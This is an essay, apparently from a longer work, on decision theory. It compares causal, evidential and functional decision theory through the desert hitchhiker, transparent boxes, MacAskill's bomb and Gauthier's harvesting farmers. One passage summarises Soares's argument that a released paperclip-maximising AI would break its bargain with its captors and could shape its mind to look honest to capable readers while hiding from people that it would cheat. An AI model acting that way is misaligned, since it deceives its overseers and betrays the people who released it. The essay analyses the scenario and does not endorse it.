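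Suppose the detour costs him $200 and one traveller in ten would pay. A traveller he hasn't read brings in $100 on average, so he would lose $100 by taking her. Now suppose he reads the faces of 1,000 travellers, 100 of whom would pay. He reads 99 of those 100 as honest, along with 9 of the other 900. So 99 of the 108 who look honest to him will pay, and the average traveller in that group brings in about $917, or $717 after the detour. Only 1 of the remaining 892 would pay, so he should leave them all behind.

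Over the 1,000 travellers, he collects $99,000 and spends $21,600 on detours. Without his skill, he would do best to drive past everyone and earn nothing, so the skill is worth $77.40 per traveller.

The driver's benefit is causal, because a traveller left in the desert can't pay him and his help is part of what brings about the payment. He can't influence what sort of person she is, and once he has read her face, he learns nothing more about her from his own decision. His best choice is therefore the same under CDT, EDT and FDT. The predictor in Weber's game valued accuracy for its own sake, whereas the driver cares about it only because it gets him paid. His payoff depends on whether the traveller later chooses to pay, so he benefits from finding people who will pay even when it is against their interest.

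Whether the rescuer acts on his reading depends on his skill and on how many travellers would pay. If one in ten would pay, he has to be at least 69% accurate before someone who looks honest is worth a $200 detour. At 60% accuracy, only one in seven of the people he reads as honest would pay, so he would leave everyone.

The opposite can happen when payers are common. If 97 travellers in 100 would pay and the rescuer reads faces with 99% accuracy, even someone he judges to be a liar has about a one in four chance of paying, so he would take everybody. A self-interested traveller who knew this would have no reason to pay on any of the three theories. If enough travellers realised this, the share of payers would fall until the rescuer had to read faces again.

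### The trust game

Economists call a game with this structure a trust game. One player can give up something worth more to the other, who then chooses whether to return some of the gain.

| | Driver | Traveller |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves her | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
| He helps and she pays | $800 | −$1,000 |
| He helps and she refuses | −$200 | $0 |

Both players prefer the second row to the first. But once a selfish traveller is in town, she prefers the third row, and a driver who expects this won't rescue her. Reading her face lets the driver's move depend on what she would do after the rescue, without changing any of the payoffs.

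In a note to *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (2012), the psychologist Joachim Krueger and his colleagues describe Newcomb's problem as a trust game with the order of moves reversed. Someone who takes only the opaque box trusts the predictor to have filled it. In an ordinary trust game, the second player may repay the first partly to honour the first player's willingness to take a risk. The predictor can't do this because he has already moved, so Krueger and his colleagues think he should be harder to trust than a person. They defend evidential reasoning in social dilemmas and point out that the order of moves makes no difference to an argument based on a common cause.

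Unlike the agent with the boxes, the traveller is the one the other player trusts, and the moves come in the usual order, so she knows when she chooses that the driver took a risk for her. Most people in her place would probably pay out of gratitude or because they had promised, and CDT would recommend paying to anyone who valued keeping such a promise at more than $1,000. We can therefore learn little about which decision theory people follow from whether they repay their rescuers. The theories disagree only about a traveller who gives no weight to gratitude or promises.

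### At the cash machine

Suppose that such a traveller has reached the city. Paying now can't change whether she was rescued, so its causal benefit is minus $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommended the cooperative act because it was evidence that the opaque box contained money. Here the traveller already knows that the driver rescued her, and refusing to pay wouldn't make her any less sure of it. The evidential benefit of paying is therefore also minus $1,000, and both EDT and CDT recommend that she refuse. If she follows either theory and foresees this while she is still in the desert, she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will probably leave her to die.

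FDT recommends paying because it treats observations differently. A follower of CDT or EDT first updates her beliefs on what she sees and then compares her options. A follower of FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain, uses what she sees to identify which output she is choosing, in this case her procedure's output for the input "I am in the city and the driver wants his money". She asks which output would have the best results, including its effect on the driver's earlier prediction. If the output is "refuse", he probably saw that she would refuse and left her in the desert.

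In effect, she is comparing two policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes in advance what to do in each situation she might face. With a 99% accurate driver, their expected losses are

loss from paying = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

loss from refusing = 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

Paying is the better policy by $979,010, and it stays better as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 0.5003. That threshold is slightly lower than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because a payer whom the driver misreads never pays the $1,000. Yudkowsky likewise says that the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces, provided the traveller values the increase in her chance of survival at more than $1,000. But if only one traveller in ten would pay, a driver who was right 51% of the time wouldn't stop for anyone. A policy of paying helps the traveller only if the driver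 is accurate enough to make the detour worthwhile for him.

More generally, suppose the driver takes a fraction a of the people who would pay and a fraction b of those who wouldn't. Paying is the better policy if 999,000 × a is greater than 1,000,000 × b, that is, if the driver takes refusers less than 99.9% as often as payers.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways an agent could conclude that she should pay. A "timeless" agent reasons in the city that if her procedure output "refuse" there, she would have died in the desert. An "updateless" agent works out the best policy for every situation she might face and keeps to it whatever she later sees. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT as a choice between acts, but they say they prefer a version that chooses policies, a difference that doesn't matter here.

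FDT recommends paying only if the driver's reading of her depends on how she reasons in the city. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the output of her procedure determines both whether she pays and what she knows in the desert about whether she will pay, and she can't keep this knowledge from showing on her face. The driver can also ask whether she has really thought it through or expects to think differently later.

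This works if she forecasts her behaviour by thinking through what she would decide at the cash machine. But suppose she is ashamed because she has cheated three drivers before, and she bases her forecast only on that record. Her blush then reveals her past without modelling the reasoning she will do in town. The driver may predict her behaviour just as accurately, but FDT gives her much less reason to pay.

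### Whose interest does paying serve?

When an agent faces a predictor or a copy, EDT and FDT usually agree about what she should expect for herself if she cooperates, but they disagree about the traveller once she is in the city. Under EDT, she takes account of everything she knows, including that she has been rescued, so she can expect to be $1,000 richer if she refuses to pay than if she pays. Under FDT, she has to take account of a death that she knows didn't happen.

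FDT's recommendation to the son deciding whether to have children was similar, but the case for paying the driver is stronger. Before the son existed, there was nobody whose interests his policy could serve. The traveller already existed in the desert, and because her life was at stake, it was strongly in her interest to be someone who would pay. But by the time she reaches the cash machine, she has already received all of that benefit. If she cares only about how her life goes from then on, paying makes it worse. It also makes her life as a whole worse, since being rescued and keeping the $1,000 is better than being rescued and losing it.

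A follower of FDT would reply that this better life is hardly ever available, because only 1% of refusers get a lift. That is a good reason to want to be a payer, but it shows that the act of paying is rational only if we also accept that an act should be judged by the policy it belongs to.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill notes that a theory can evaluate acts, but it can also evaluate characters, dispositions, rules or decision procedures. He complains that it is unclear which of these FDT is supposed to evaluate, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT gets the most utility means different things depending on the answer. A follower of CDT can agree that a disposition to pay is worth $979,010 more than a disposition to refuse, and would gladly bind herself to pay while in the desert if she could. She can still hold that refusing is the better act once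 she is in town. Parfit accepts this sort of gap between the best disposition and the rational act, while the philosopher David Gauthier tries to close it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the gap is acceptable. In their view, a theory whose followers should, by its own standards, abandon it before the next such problem is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice. They ask the reader to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from a daughter they love, in case she comes to believe the correct theory and does worse as a result. This is uncomfortable for a follower of CDT, but it isn't a contradiction, because a parent could know that a belief was true and still have reason to hope her daughter never held it.

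### When both boxes are transparent

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to one-boxing in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which they credit to a 2006 book by Drescher. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the larger box only if he expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. She now sees that both are full.

She can take only the larger box and get $1,000,000, or take both and get $1,001,000. Had the larger box been empty, she would have taken the $1,000. Subtracting $1,000 from each of these three amounts gives the traveller's payoffs, with death set at zero: $999,000 if she pays, $1,000,000 if she refuses and nothing if the driver leaves her. With a 99% accurate predictor, a policy of taking one box when both are full is worth $990,010 and a policy of taking both is worth $11,000, a difference of $979,010 again. CDT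 and EDT recommend taking both boxes, because she can see the million, while FDT recommends taking only the larger one.

In his talk, Drescher explains why the predictor's rule has to refer to what the agent sees. A transparent box, unlike an opaque one, shows her the forecast, so a simulation of her would seem to require its own result before it could begin. Drescher avoids this by having the predictor simulate her as if the million were there. The predictor then puts the million in the real box only if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000.

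Drescher thinks that someone who can see the million in the larger box should still take only that box, even though taking both wouldn't make the money disappear. If she were to take both, the past state of the universe would have to have been one that led to her taking both. The predictor would have detected this and left the larger box empty. Drescher knows that the box isn't in fact empty, and says his conclusion is too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk. But he points out that people who accept it do better than people who reject it, because those who reject it would never see the million.

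Schwarz rejects this use of "if". If the agent sees a million in one box and a thousand in the other, she would get both sums by taking both boxes. He grants that people who take one box end up richer, but he still thinks taking both is rational. This position seems much more reasonable with transparent boxes, where the agent holds fixed only what she can see, than in the twin dilemma, where she had to hold fixed an act that she couldn't observe and that was certain to match her own. Drescher's conditional may be true, but it is harder to see why someone who wants money should choose by it when she can already see whether the million is there.

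Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Since the problems have the same structure, they suspect the difference comes from how the problems are described. One describes visible money, while the other describes a death in the desert, and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions aren't very trustworthy. But betrayal gives most people an additional reason to pay, one that has no place in an argument about a self-interested agent. The version with boxes is the better test because it leaves that reason out, and fewer people give FDT's answer to it.

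Their argument about the value of information applies only to EDT. A follower of EDT takes one box and expects $990,000 when the boxes are opaque, but she expects only $11,000 when they are transparent. If the predictor would take a blindfold into account, she would pay up to $979,000 to wear one. Wells's agent with the light had the same problem when she paid $2,000 not to look. A follower of FDT gains nothing from the blindfold, since she takes one box with or without it.

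Drescher extends his reasoning to someone who has received help from one person and can now help another. Her decision may resemble her benefactor's earlier decision whether to help her. Drescher thinks this may give her a reason to help for the sake of the help she has already had, even if her benefactor never finds out. For a self-interested agent, this case is weaker than the case for paying the driver, because the driver examined the agent in particular, while the benefactor may never have thought about what the person he helped would do. The two decisions are connected only if both people reason in similar ways, and Drescher admits that he knows of no fully satisfactory account of how strong this connection is between imperfectly rational people.

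### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is a case with the same structure but a much less attractive result. The last person in the universe, who has a happy life, must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to see which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. The predictor makes one error in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left.

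CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's procedure output "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. He thinks this violates a principle that any plausible theory must satisfy, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each option would get her, should choose the option with the highest utility.

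Left is a very good policy. Even if burning to death were as bad as losing a trillion trillion dollars, taking Left would cost $1 in expectation, compared with $100 for taking Right. A defender of FDT can compare the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The bet was good even though he lost. But unlike the gambler, who can't take back his bet, the agent can still save her life for $100. The analogy supports choosing Left as a policy in advance, but it gives her no reason to carry out that policy once she can see the bomb, unless she already accepts that policies determine which acts are rational.

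The result also depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb and no note, she responded to a different input. A follower of FDT could then take Left when she knows nothing about the contents and Right when she sees a bomb. MacAskill gets his result only if the predictor showed the simulated agent a bomb and the same note, much as the box is presumed full in Drescher's simulation. The case can include this, so the reply only makes the description more precise.

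Another reply is that nobody could be so sure of the predictor's record. Suppose the agent thought, before seeing the boxes, that the predictor might be a fraud who puts a bomb in Left for everyone. If burning to death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT also recommends Right when she gave this a probability above one in 10,000. This makes FDT's advice much less alarming in practice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's case, in which the agent has no such doubt.

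The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps FDT's recommendations but explains them as something like cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. This explanation fits the traveller fairly well, because her past self needed the lift and got it by being someone who would pay. It fits the bomb case less well. The agent's past self would have liked to save $100, but the policy has already failed to save it in this case, and she would burn to death by following it.

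Paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since the traveller knows for certain that refusing would leave her $1,000 better off. So does leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box. Anyone who thinks it rational for a selfish traveller to pay has therefore already rejected the principle, and MacAskill can't use it against them without begging the question. But the bomb case shows how much they have to accept if they reject it. They could make an exception when the prediction is visibly wrong, and take Right whenever there is a bomb in Left. A predictor who simulated that response would put the bomb there, so the exception would cost them $100. Refusing to pay in town is also an exception to a useful policy, but for a traveller whom the driver can read, it would usually mean death. This difference may be why so many people are willing to pay the driver but not to take Left.

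MacAskill's remaining objections matter more for ordinary drivers. He objects that FDT gives the same answer as CDT when a forecast rests only on statistics, such as Scots tending to take one box and the English both. He thinks the appeal of one-boxing does not depend on how the predictor makes his forecast. Under FDT, a self-interested traveller whose driver trusted her because of her accent should likewise refuse to pay him.

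MacAskill also imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical process gradually becomes more like an agent making predictions. FDT's advice must switch somewhere in the series, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference. A similar series could run from a driver with a gadget that detects blushing to one who reconstructs the traveller's whole train of thought. A follower of FDT could reply that the dependence grows gradually along the series, and that any theory's advice can switch when two options are nearly equal in value. This is a fair answer if dependence comes in degrees, but FDT has no agreed way to measure dependence.

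Finally, MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical system runs. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two run different procedures if the sign means "negative" there too, but the same procedure in different notation if people there use it to mean "positive". Whether a face-reader's mental model runs the traveller's procedure might likewise depend on interpretation. We would have to settle this before using FDT to decide whether she should pay. EDT and CDT don't require an answer, but on both she should refuse.

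### When the help would have come anyway

Nate Soares, who helped develop FDT, argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* against some people's view that the theory shows clever agents will be kind to each other. He imagines someone called Omicron, who fills one box with $1,000,000 and another with $1,000 and invites an agent to take either or both. A follower of FDT takes both, because Omicron would have filled the boxes whatever she was going to do, and leaving $1,000 behind would gain her nothing. For the same reason, she defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

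A driver who rescues everyone he meets is in the same position as the rock. If a and b are both 1, refusers get a lift just as often as payers, so under FDT a self-interested traveller should keep her $1,000. None of the three theories addresses whether she owes him anything.

Soares allows an exception. Suppose that 10% of an agent's opponents are such rocks, and that the other 90% cooperate only with agents who cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. She should then cooperate with the rocks, because otherwise the other 90% would not cooperate with her. Similarly, a traveller might pay the saint if most drivers rescued only people who would pay a saint. Soares doubts that enough agents are like this for it to matter in his own case.

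In that case, people have locked up an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and they would release it in return for half of the universe. After its release, the AI is in the traveller's position. It is already free, and handing over half of the universe would halve the number of paperclips it could make. By the reasoning that applied to the driver, keeping the bargain is the better policy only if people would be less than half as likely to release an AI that was going to cheat as one that was going to keep the bargain.

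Soares thinks people would normally fail this test. They might look at the AI's code, guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, and decide that an expected quarter of the universe is better than they could hope for from the next AI. But they would release a cheat just as readily if it looked the same to them, so the AI would conclude that its betrayal made no difference to its release. He adds that the AI could also arrange its mind so that more capable readers could see it would deal honestly with them, while people could not tell it would cheat them. To bargain successfully, people would have to understand the AI in great depth, and Soares thinks anyone who could do that could probably build an AI that helped them without a bargain.

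The argument is less secure for small shares. If the AI had to return only a billionth of what it gained, it would do better to return it as long as people were even slightly more than a billionth less likely to release an AI that would keep everything. One commenter thinks Soares is right about large shares but fails to rule out that an AI would spend somewhere between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. In the post, Soares replies to a similar suggestion about a single star system. He guesses that a superintelligent AI could become confident enough that its captors had not been looking in the right place, and compares the evidence it would need to about 75 coin tosses. For the argument to work, people's decision to release this particular AI must have depended on what it would do, and it isn't enough that they are generally better at approving safe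 AIs than dangerous ones.

Wei Dai, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among those who explored similar ideas before them, recalled in the comments that Yudkowsky had once been more hopeful. Yudkowsky had argued that smart players should cooperate even in rounds they know will stay private, because less capable players would foresee a rule of defecting in such rounds. Dai took this to imply that people and an AI with different values could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. He concluded that if nobody could work out how to give an AI human values, people should build it anyway, and it should treat them well. Yudkowsky answered that his less capable players could still simulate others faithfully, and that he hadn't realized they were discussing humans. His earlier argument therefore also requires a partner who can predict, so it doesn't apply to a driver who can't read faces.

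Another commenter on Soares's post hoped that agents might be kind for a different reason. An updateless agent chooses its policy from a standpoint before its observations, and if that standpoint were early enough, it might not yet know which agent it was. It would then have some reason to favour policies that were good for everyone. The commenter quotes Christiano, who is sure that one should commit to something like updateless reasoning from now on, but can't tell how far back the standpoint should go. He wonders whether it should precede his knowledge of his own values, or even of basic arithmetic. The traveller only has to go back as far as the desert, where she already knew whose life was at stake. If she went back to a point before she knew that, she could no longer use her own interests to choose a policy.

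## Returning a neighbour's help with the harvest

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts David Hume's story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and her neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone, but he will help her only if he expects her to help him in return. After the harvest she is selling her farm and retiring to Florida, where she is unlikely to meet anyone from the community again. She doesn't care what happens to him. If he helps her, she will already have everything she wanted from him by the time his crops ripen.

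The numbers below come from a later version of the story in the same article.

| | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't help | 5 | 9 |
| He helps and she helps in return | 8 | 10 |
| He helps and she leaves | 10 | 0 |

The moves come in the same order as in the desert rescue. If the neighbour foresees that she will leave, he stays at home and she gets 5. Gauthier assumes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and she is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will persuade him. He has already made his prediction by the time she decides whether to help, which makes him a past predictor.

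Whether returning the help is in her interest depends on whether she assesses the act, the disposition or the whole course of action. Once he has helped her, helping him leaves her 2 worse off on both the causal and the evidential accounts. But being disposed to return help is worth 3 to her if he can see that she is, because she gets 8 instead of 5. Giving the assurance and then honouring it is also worth 3 more to her than giving none. Parfit holds that the disposition can be best for her while the act is still irrational. Gauthier thinks the act is rational because it belongs to the best course she can choose. An orthodox objector considers only what she can still gain, and so sees no reason for her to help.

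### A good disposition and an irrational act

Parfit describes someone as never self-denying if she never does what she believes will be worse for herself. The Self-interest Theory counts this as the supremely rational disposition, but a farmer who has it will harvest alone if her neighbour can read her. Parfit calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives her will, on the whole, achieve them less well. He sets aside people who simply miscalculate, such as a thief who underestimates the police. The farmer may never miscalculate and still lose out, because her loss comes from her disposition and not from anything she does.

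Parfit denies that the theory fails in its own terms. Its one substantive aim for her is that her life go as well as possible, and this doesn't include having the supremely rational disposition. If she would do better as a trustworthy person, then under the theory she should become one if she can. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor's advice is not to blame.

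On this theory, the farmer should therefore become someone who will act irrationally by the theory's own standard. Parfit defends this with an example that draws on the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him crazy for a while, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, although the man's actions under its influence are not.

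On this view, the farmer can't avoid acting irrationally, because she does so if she passes up the chance to become trustworthy, and also if she becomes trustworthy and then helps her neighbour. Parfit thinks this is no objection to the theory, because the man with the safe is in the same position. *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (Mintoff 1996) argues that Parfit's replies on this point are all inadequate. The two cases differ in at least one important way, since the drug stops the man from reasoning, whereas the farmer could help her neighbour after thinking clearly about Florida and everything else. To call her irrational, Parfit has to say that her reasoning went wrong when she gave weight to her assurance, which Gauthier disputes.

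She may also need to change her beliefs if she can't bring herself to do what she considers irrational. Parfit imagines paying hypnotists to convince people that keeping a promise is rational even when it leaves them worse off, and then to make them forget where they got the belief. The belief might be very useful, but he points out that this wouldn't be evidence that it was true.

He supports this with a story about two people on a desert island. One has enslaved the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave turns himself into someone who ignores all threats and believes that this is rational, which should set him free. But the master briefly forgets this and threatens him again to get a coconut. The slave refuses, and the master kills them both. It was rational for the slave to acquire the belief, but Parfit thinks ignoring that threat was still irrational.

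The story is a good counterexample to the principle that an act is rational whenever it was rational to become disposed to do it. It counts less against the farmer, because her disposition has already brought her the help she wanted, while the slave's was supposed to save him and instead got him killed.

### Gauthier on aims and reasons

Gauthier accepts that the farmer aims for her life to go as well as possible, but he denies that her reasons for each act must come directly from this aim. If they always did, she couldn't sincerely assure her neighbour that she would help him, just as Parfit's stranded man couldn't sincerely promise to pay, and her life would go worse by that same standard.

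Her best outcome would be to give a sincere assurance and then leave, which is worth 10. She could end up doing both, since people change their minds, but she can't plan to do both, because a sincere assurance requires that she intend to honour it. The best plan she can choose is to give the assurance and honour it, which is worth 8.

Gauthier then answers an objector who changes his position several times. The objector first says she has a reason to help her neighbour but a better reason to leave. Gauthier replies that she would know this when she spoke to her neighbour, and so couldn't be sincere. The objector next suggests that reasons change in strength, so that the whole course of action matters most this week and her remaining prospects matter most later, but she can foresee that too. Finally, he says she should convince herself of something false about what is rational. Gauthier says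 in a footnote that this objector might be Parfit.

Gauthier finds no formal contradiction in that view, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when another account doesn't. The objector treats an act somewhat like a belief, which is true or false however someone arrived at it. On this view, an act succeeds or fails on its own, according to whether it makes the agent's life go best from then on. Gauthier sees no need for such a standard. If a person wants her life to go well, the overall effect of the way she deliberates is what matters, including the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects. Deliberating in a way that honours assurances makes it possible to give them, so he concludes that both this way of deliberating and the acts it selects are rational.

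Gauthier doesn't think people should honour every assurance. In *Assure and Threaten*, he asks whether the later act is intentionally compatible with the earlier one, meaning that the agent could have done the earlier act while intending to do the later one. The farmer could not have sincerely assured his neighbour of help while intending to leave, so leaving is incompatible with the assurance. Someone who buys a plane ticket can still stay at home, because she could have bought the ticket without intending to use it.

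When an earlier act restricts the agent in this way, she should respect the restriction if she expects her life to go at least as well under the best act it allows as it would have gone had she never restricted herself. Otherwise, she should do whatever is now best for her. The farmer expects 8 if she helps her neighbour and would have had 5 without the assurance, so she should help him.

Gauthier uses two smaller examples to show which commitments the test requires someone to keep. In the first, a buyer offers $100 for an object that she should have known its owner would sell for $50. She now has the object and could get away without paying. If it is worth $100 to her, she is no worse off for having made the offer, so she should pay. In the second, someone promises to meet an acquaintance, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. She would have done better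 to promise nothing, so she may stay at home and prepare. The test can't also require that an offer was the best one available, because nobody would sell to a buyer who paid only if she still thought that her offer had been the best.

### Bad luck and failed threats

In the numerical version of the story, helping each other has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Her expected payoff is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than 5, so she would like to give the assurance. But if she is unlucky, honouring it will give her 0, and by Gauthier's test she should then leave without helping. The only promise she can sincerely make is to help if her luck is good. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, and he gets 9 by staying at home, so he doesn't help her.

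One way to avoid this would be to honour any assurance that was rational to give. Gauthier defended that view in the 1980s and concluded that a country could rationally carry out a threat of nuclear retaliation that had failed to deter. He gave the view up in 1994 because of what it implies about threats. Suppose the two farmers have always maintained a lane together. The neighbour now plans to stop, because he knows that she needs the lane and will maintain it without him. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If he ignores her and she carries out the threat, both get their worst outcome, and she ends up worse off than if she had never made it. So by the new test she shouldn't carry it out. Since she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat.

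An assurance has usually worked by the time it must be honoured, whereas a threat has to be carried out only after it has failed. Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy, so it should retaliate. A farmer who often gave risky assurances could honour those that turned out badly for the same reason, provided that she expected to be better off overall.

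The exception does not cover threats that Gauthier calls apocalyptic, which would bring utter disaster on the person who made them if she carried them out. No policy could make up for that loss, so a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even when it would very probably work. He admits that she may do worse than if she had been able to commit herself. He had hoped to describe reasons so that anyone who successfully acted on them would do as well as possible, but he concludes that no account can achieve this from every point in time.

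Gauthier's view therefore differs slightly from functional decision theory (FDT). If the neighbour accurately models what the farmer would do with good luck and with bad, always returning his help is worth 6.4 to her in advance. Under FDT, she should then help even when she knows that she has been unlucky. Under Gauthier's test, she can leave without helping unless some wider policy makes up for the loss. On both views, a traveller should pay the driver who rescued her, because she is better off than if she had made no assurance. But in MacAskill's bomb case, a policy of taking Left would leave the agent far worse off than having no policy, so under Gauthier's test she has no reason to take Left and burn. This makes his view easier to accept, although the farmer loses her neighbour's help whenever the outcome is risky and she has no wider policy.

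### Is past help a reason to do anything now?

The orthodox objector can agree that assurances are useful and still ask why the farmer should spend a week in her neighbour's field. The neighbour has already helped, and nothing the farmer does will get her more help. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, reports that Lewis took this position against Gauthier's earlier theory. Lewis held that assessing a disposition is different from assessing an act, and that it may be rational to commit oneself to behaving irrationally.

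Gauthier replied that he couldn't see how a rational person could form an intention that she knew would be irrational to carry out. According to Mintoff, this reply is ambiguous. If Gauthier meant that she can't form the intention and remain rational, his opponents agree, because they think she becomes irrational. If he meant that she can't form it at all, he was wrong, because people can expose themselves to influences that make them less rational.

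Gregory Kavka, another critic, thought that a person should reconsider a plan when the stakes are high and the plan can no longer serve its original purpose. He had nuclear deterrence in mind, where retaliation can't prevent an attack that has already happened. The farmer's assurance has already secured her neighbour's help, so it has no purpose left to serve either. If all that matters is what she can still achieve, a successful assurance gives her as little reason to act as a failed threat. Gauthier's distinction between them matters only to someone who already thinks that past events can give her a reason to act.

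In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) looks for a way in which intending to do something could make it rational to do it. Suppose a homeowner offers someone $30 now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks while he is away. She sincerely agrees, takes the money and mows the lawn, and most people wouldn't call her irrational. One possible explanation is that her intention to mow is itself just a strong desire. Others are that it prevents her from doing or choosing anything else, or that it gives her a new preference, such as a wish to stick to her plans. Gauthier's explanation is that the commitment is a reason in its own right. Mintoff argues against the other explanations, and thinks their failure would be a good reason to examine Gauthier's closely.

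This argument by elimination assumes that mowing the lawn is rational, which the orthodox objector denies for someone who cares only about her own life. Howard Sobel, whom Mintoff quotes, suggests that an orthodox critic might call it magic for an intention to make an act rational "just like that". The charge is a little unfair to Gauthier, who requires the commitment to have left the agent better off. That benefit explains why she should have made the commitment, but the objector will say that it doesn't explain why she should keep it.

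In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's theory fails by its own standard. Before the harvest, the intention that best serves the farmer's aim is to return her neighbour's help. After he has helped her, her aim is the same, but the intention that best serves it is now to leave. If she should have whichever intention best serves her aim, she should change her mind. He can foresee this, so he won't help her. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. He reports that Gauthier once replied in correspondence that a person whose commitments lapse in this way doesn't have the most useful way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks any way of deliberating that doesn't change her aims will have the same problem.

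MacIntosh concludes that, before she gives the assurance, she should change her aims so that she cares more about keeping it than about her earlier goals. Helping her neighbour will then serve her aims directly, and she will have no reason to change her mind. He expects many philosophers to regard this as bad faith, and argues that their view leads to contradictions.

MacIntosh's proposal would get the harvest in, but the farmer would now care about keeping her word as well as about how her life goes, so she would no longer be purely self-interested. He can avoid this conclusion only by saying that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's desires, whatever they are. In that case, her new desire changes what counts as a good life for her. Even then, he has replaced the selfish farmer with someone who has different interests, and hasn't shown that the selfish one should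 help.

### How well people have to read each other

Parfit and Gauthier both rely on the neighbour's ability to judge the farmer. Suppose the neighbour identifies honest and dishonest farmers correctly with the same probability, p, and helps those who seem honest. A farmer who would return his help expects 8p + 5(1 − p), and one who would leave expects 10(1 − p) + 5p, so returning help is the better disposition if p is above 0.625. The neighbour has to be surer than that before he helps. He gets 9 by staying at home, 10 if he helps and the farmer returns his help, and 0 if she leaves, so he needs to be more than 90% confident that she will return it.

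In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier considered a population whose members play prisoner's dilemmas with each other. In his terms, a straightforward maximiser always does what is best for herself at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates when she expects enough cooperation from others to make her better off than if nobody cooperated. If everyone can tell which kind of maximiser the others are, constrained maximisers benefit from cooperating with each other, and straightforward maximisers cannot exploit them.

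In his 1993 thesis, Mintoff points out a gap in this reasoning. If each of two constrained maximisers will cooperate only if she expects the other to, neither has a reason to form that expectation first, and both may defect. Critch's FairBots avoid this standoff using Löb's theorem, but people have no such proof available. Defining constrained maximisers as agents who cooperate with anyone they recognise as a constrained maximiser would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested that constrained maximisers look instead for people who would return cooperation if moving second, as the farmer does. Mintoff's counterexample is a person who would always return a favour but doesn't trust anyone else to, and so defects when both players move at once.

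Gauthier also considered people who can read each other only some of the time. In his calculation, exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u″ and mutual defection is worth a lower amount, u′. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, which no longer stands for the reliability of a single prediction. A straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one deceives and exploits her with probability q. In every other case, both players defect.

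A constrained maximiser starts from u′. She gains u″ − u′ whenever she cooperates with one of her own kind, and loses u′ whenever someone exploits her:

value of constraint = u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximiser also starts from u′, and gains 1 − u′ whenever he exploits someone:

value of straightforward maximisation = u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Constraint is the better disposition if rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

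p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The first term on the right reflects what a constrained maximiser gives up by not exploiting others, and the second reflects what she loses when others exploit her. If u″ is 2/3 and u′ is 1/3, the payoffs are those of the earlier games between programs, divided by 3. The first term is then 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r. With equal numbers of both types, r is 1/2, so p/q must exceed 3. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time, for example, straightforward maximisers must exploit them less than 30% of the time.

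The threshold falls to about 2.1 if nine people in ten are constrained maximisers, and rises to 11 if only one in ten is. A person surrounded by straightforward maximisers therefore has to be very good at spotting the exceptions before constraint benefits her. Mintoff objects that Gauthier treats everyone else's disposition as fixed while one person chooses hers. The others would be choosing too, so a full account would need to explain the value of r instead of assuming it.

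### Can people spot a defector?

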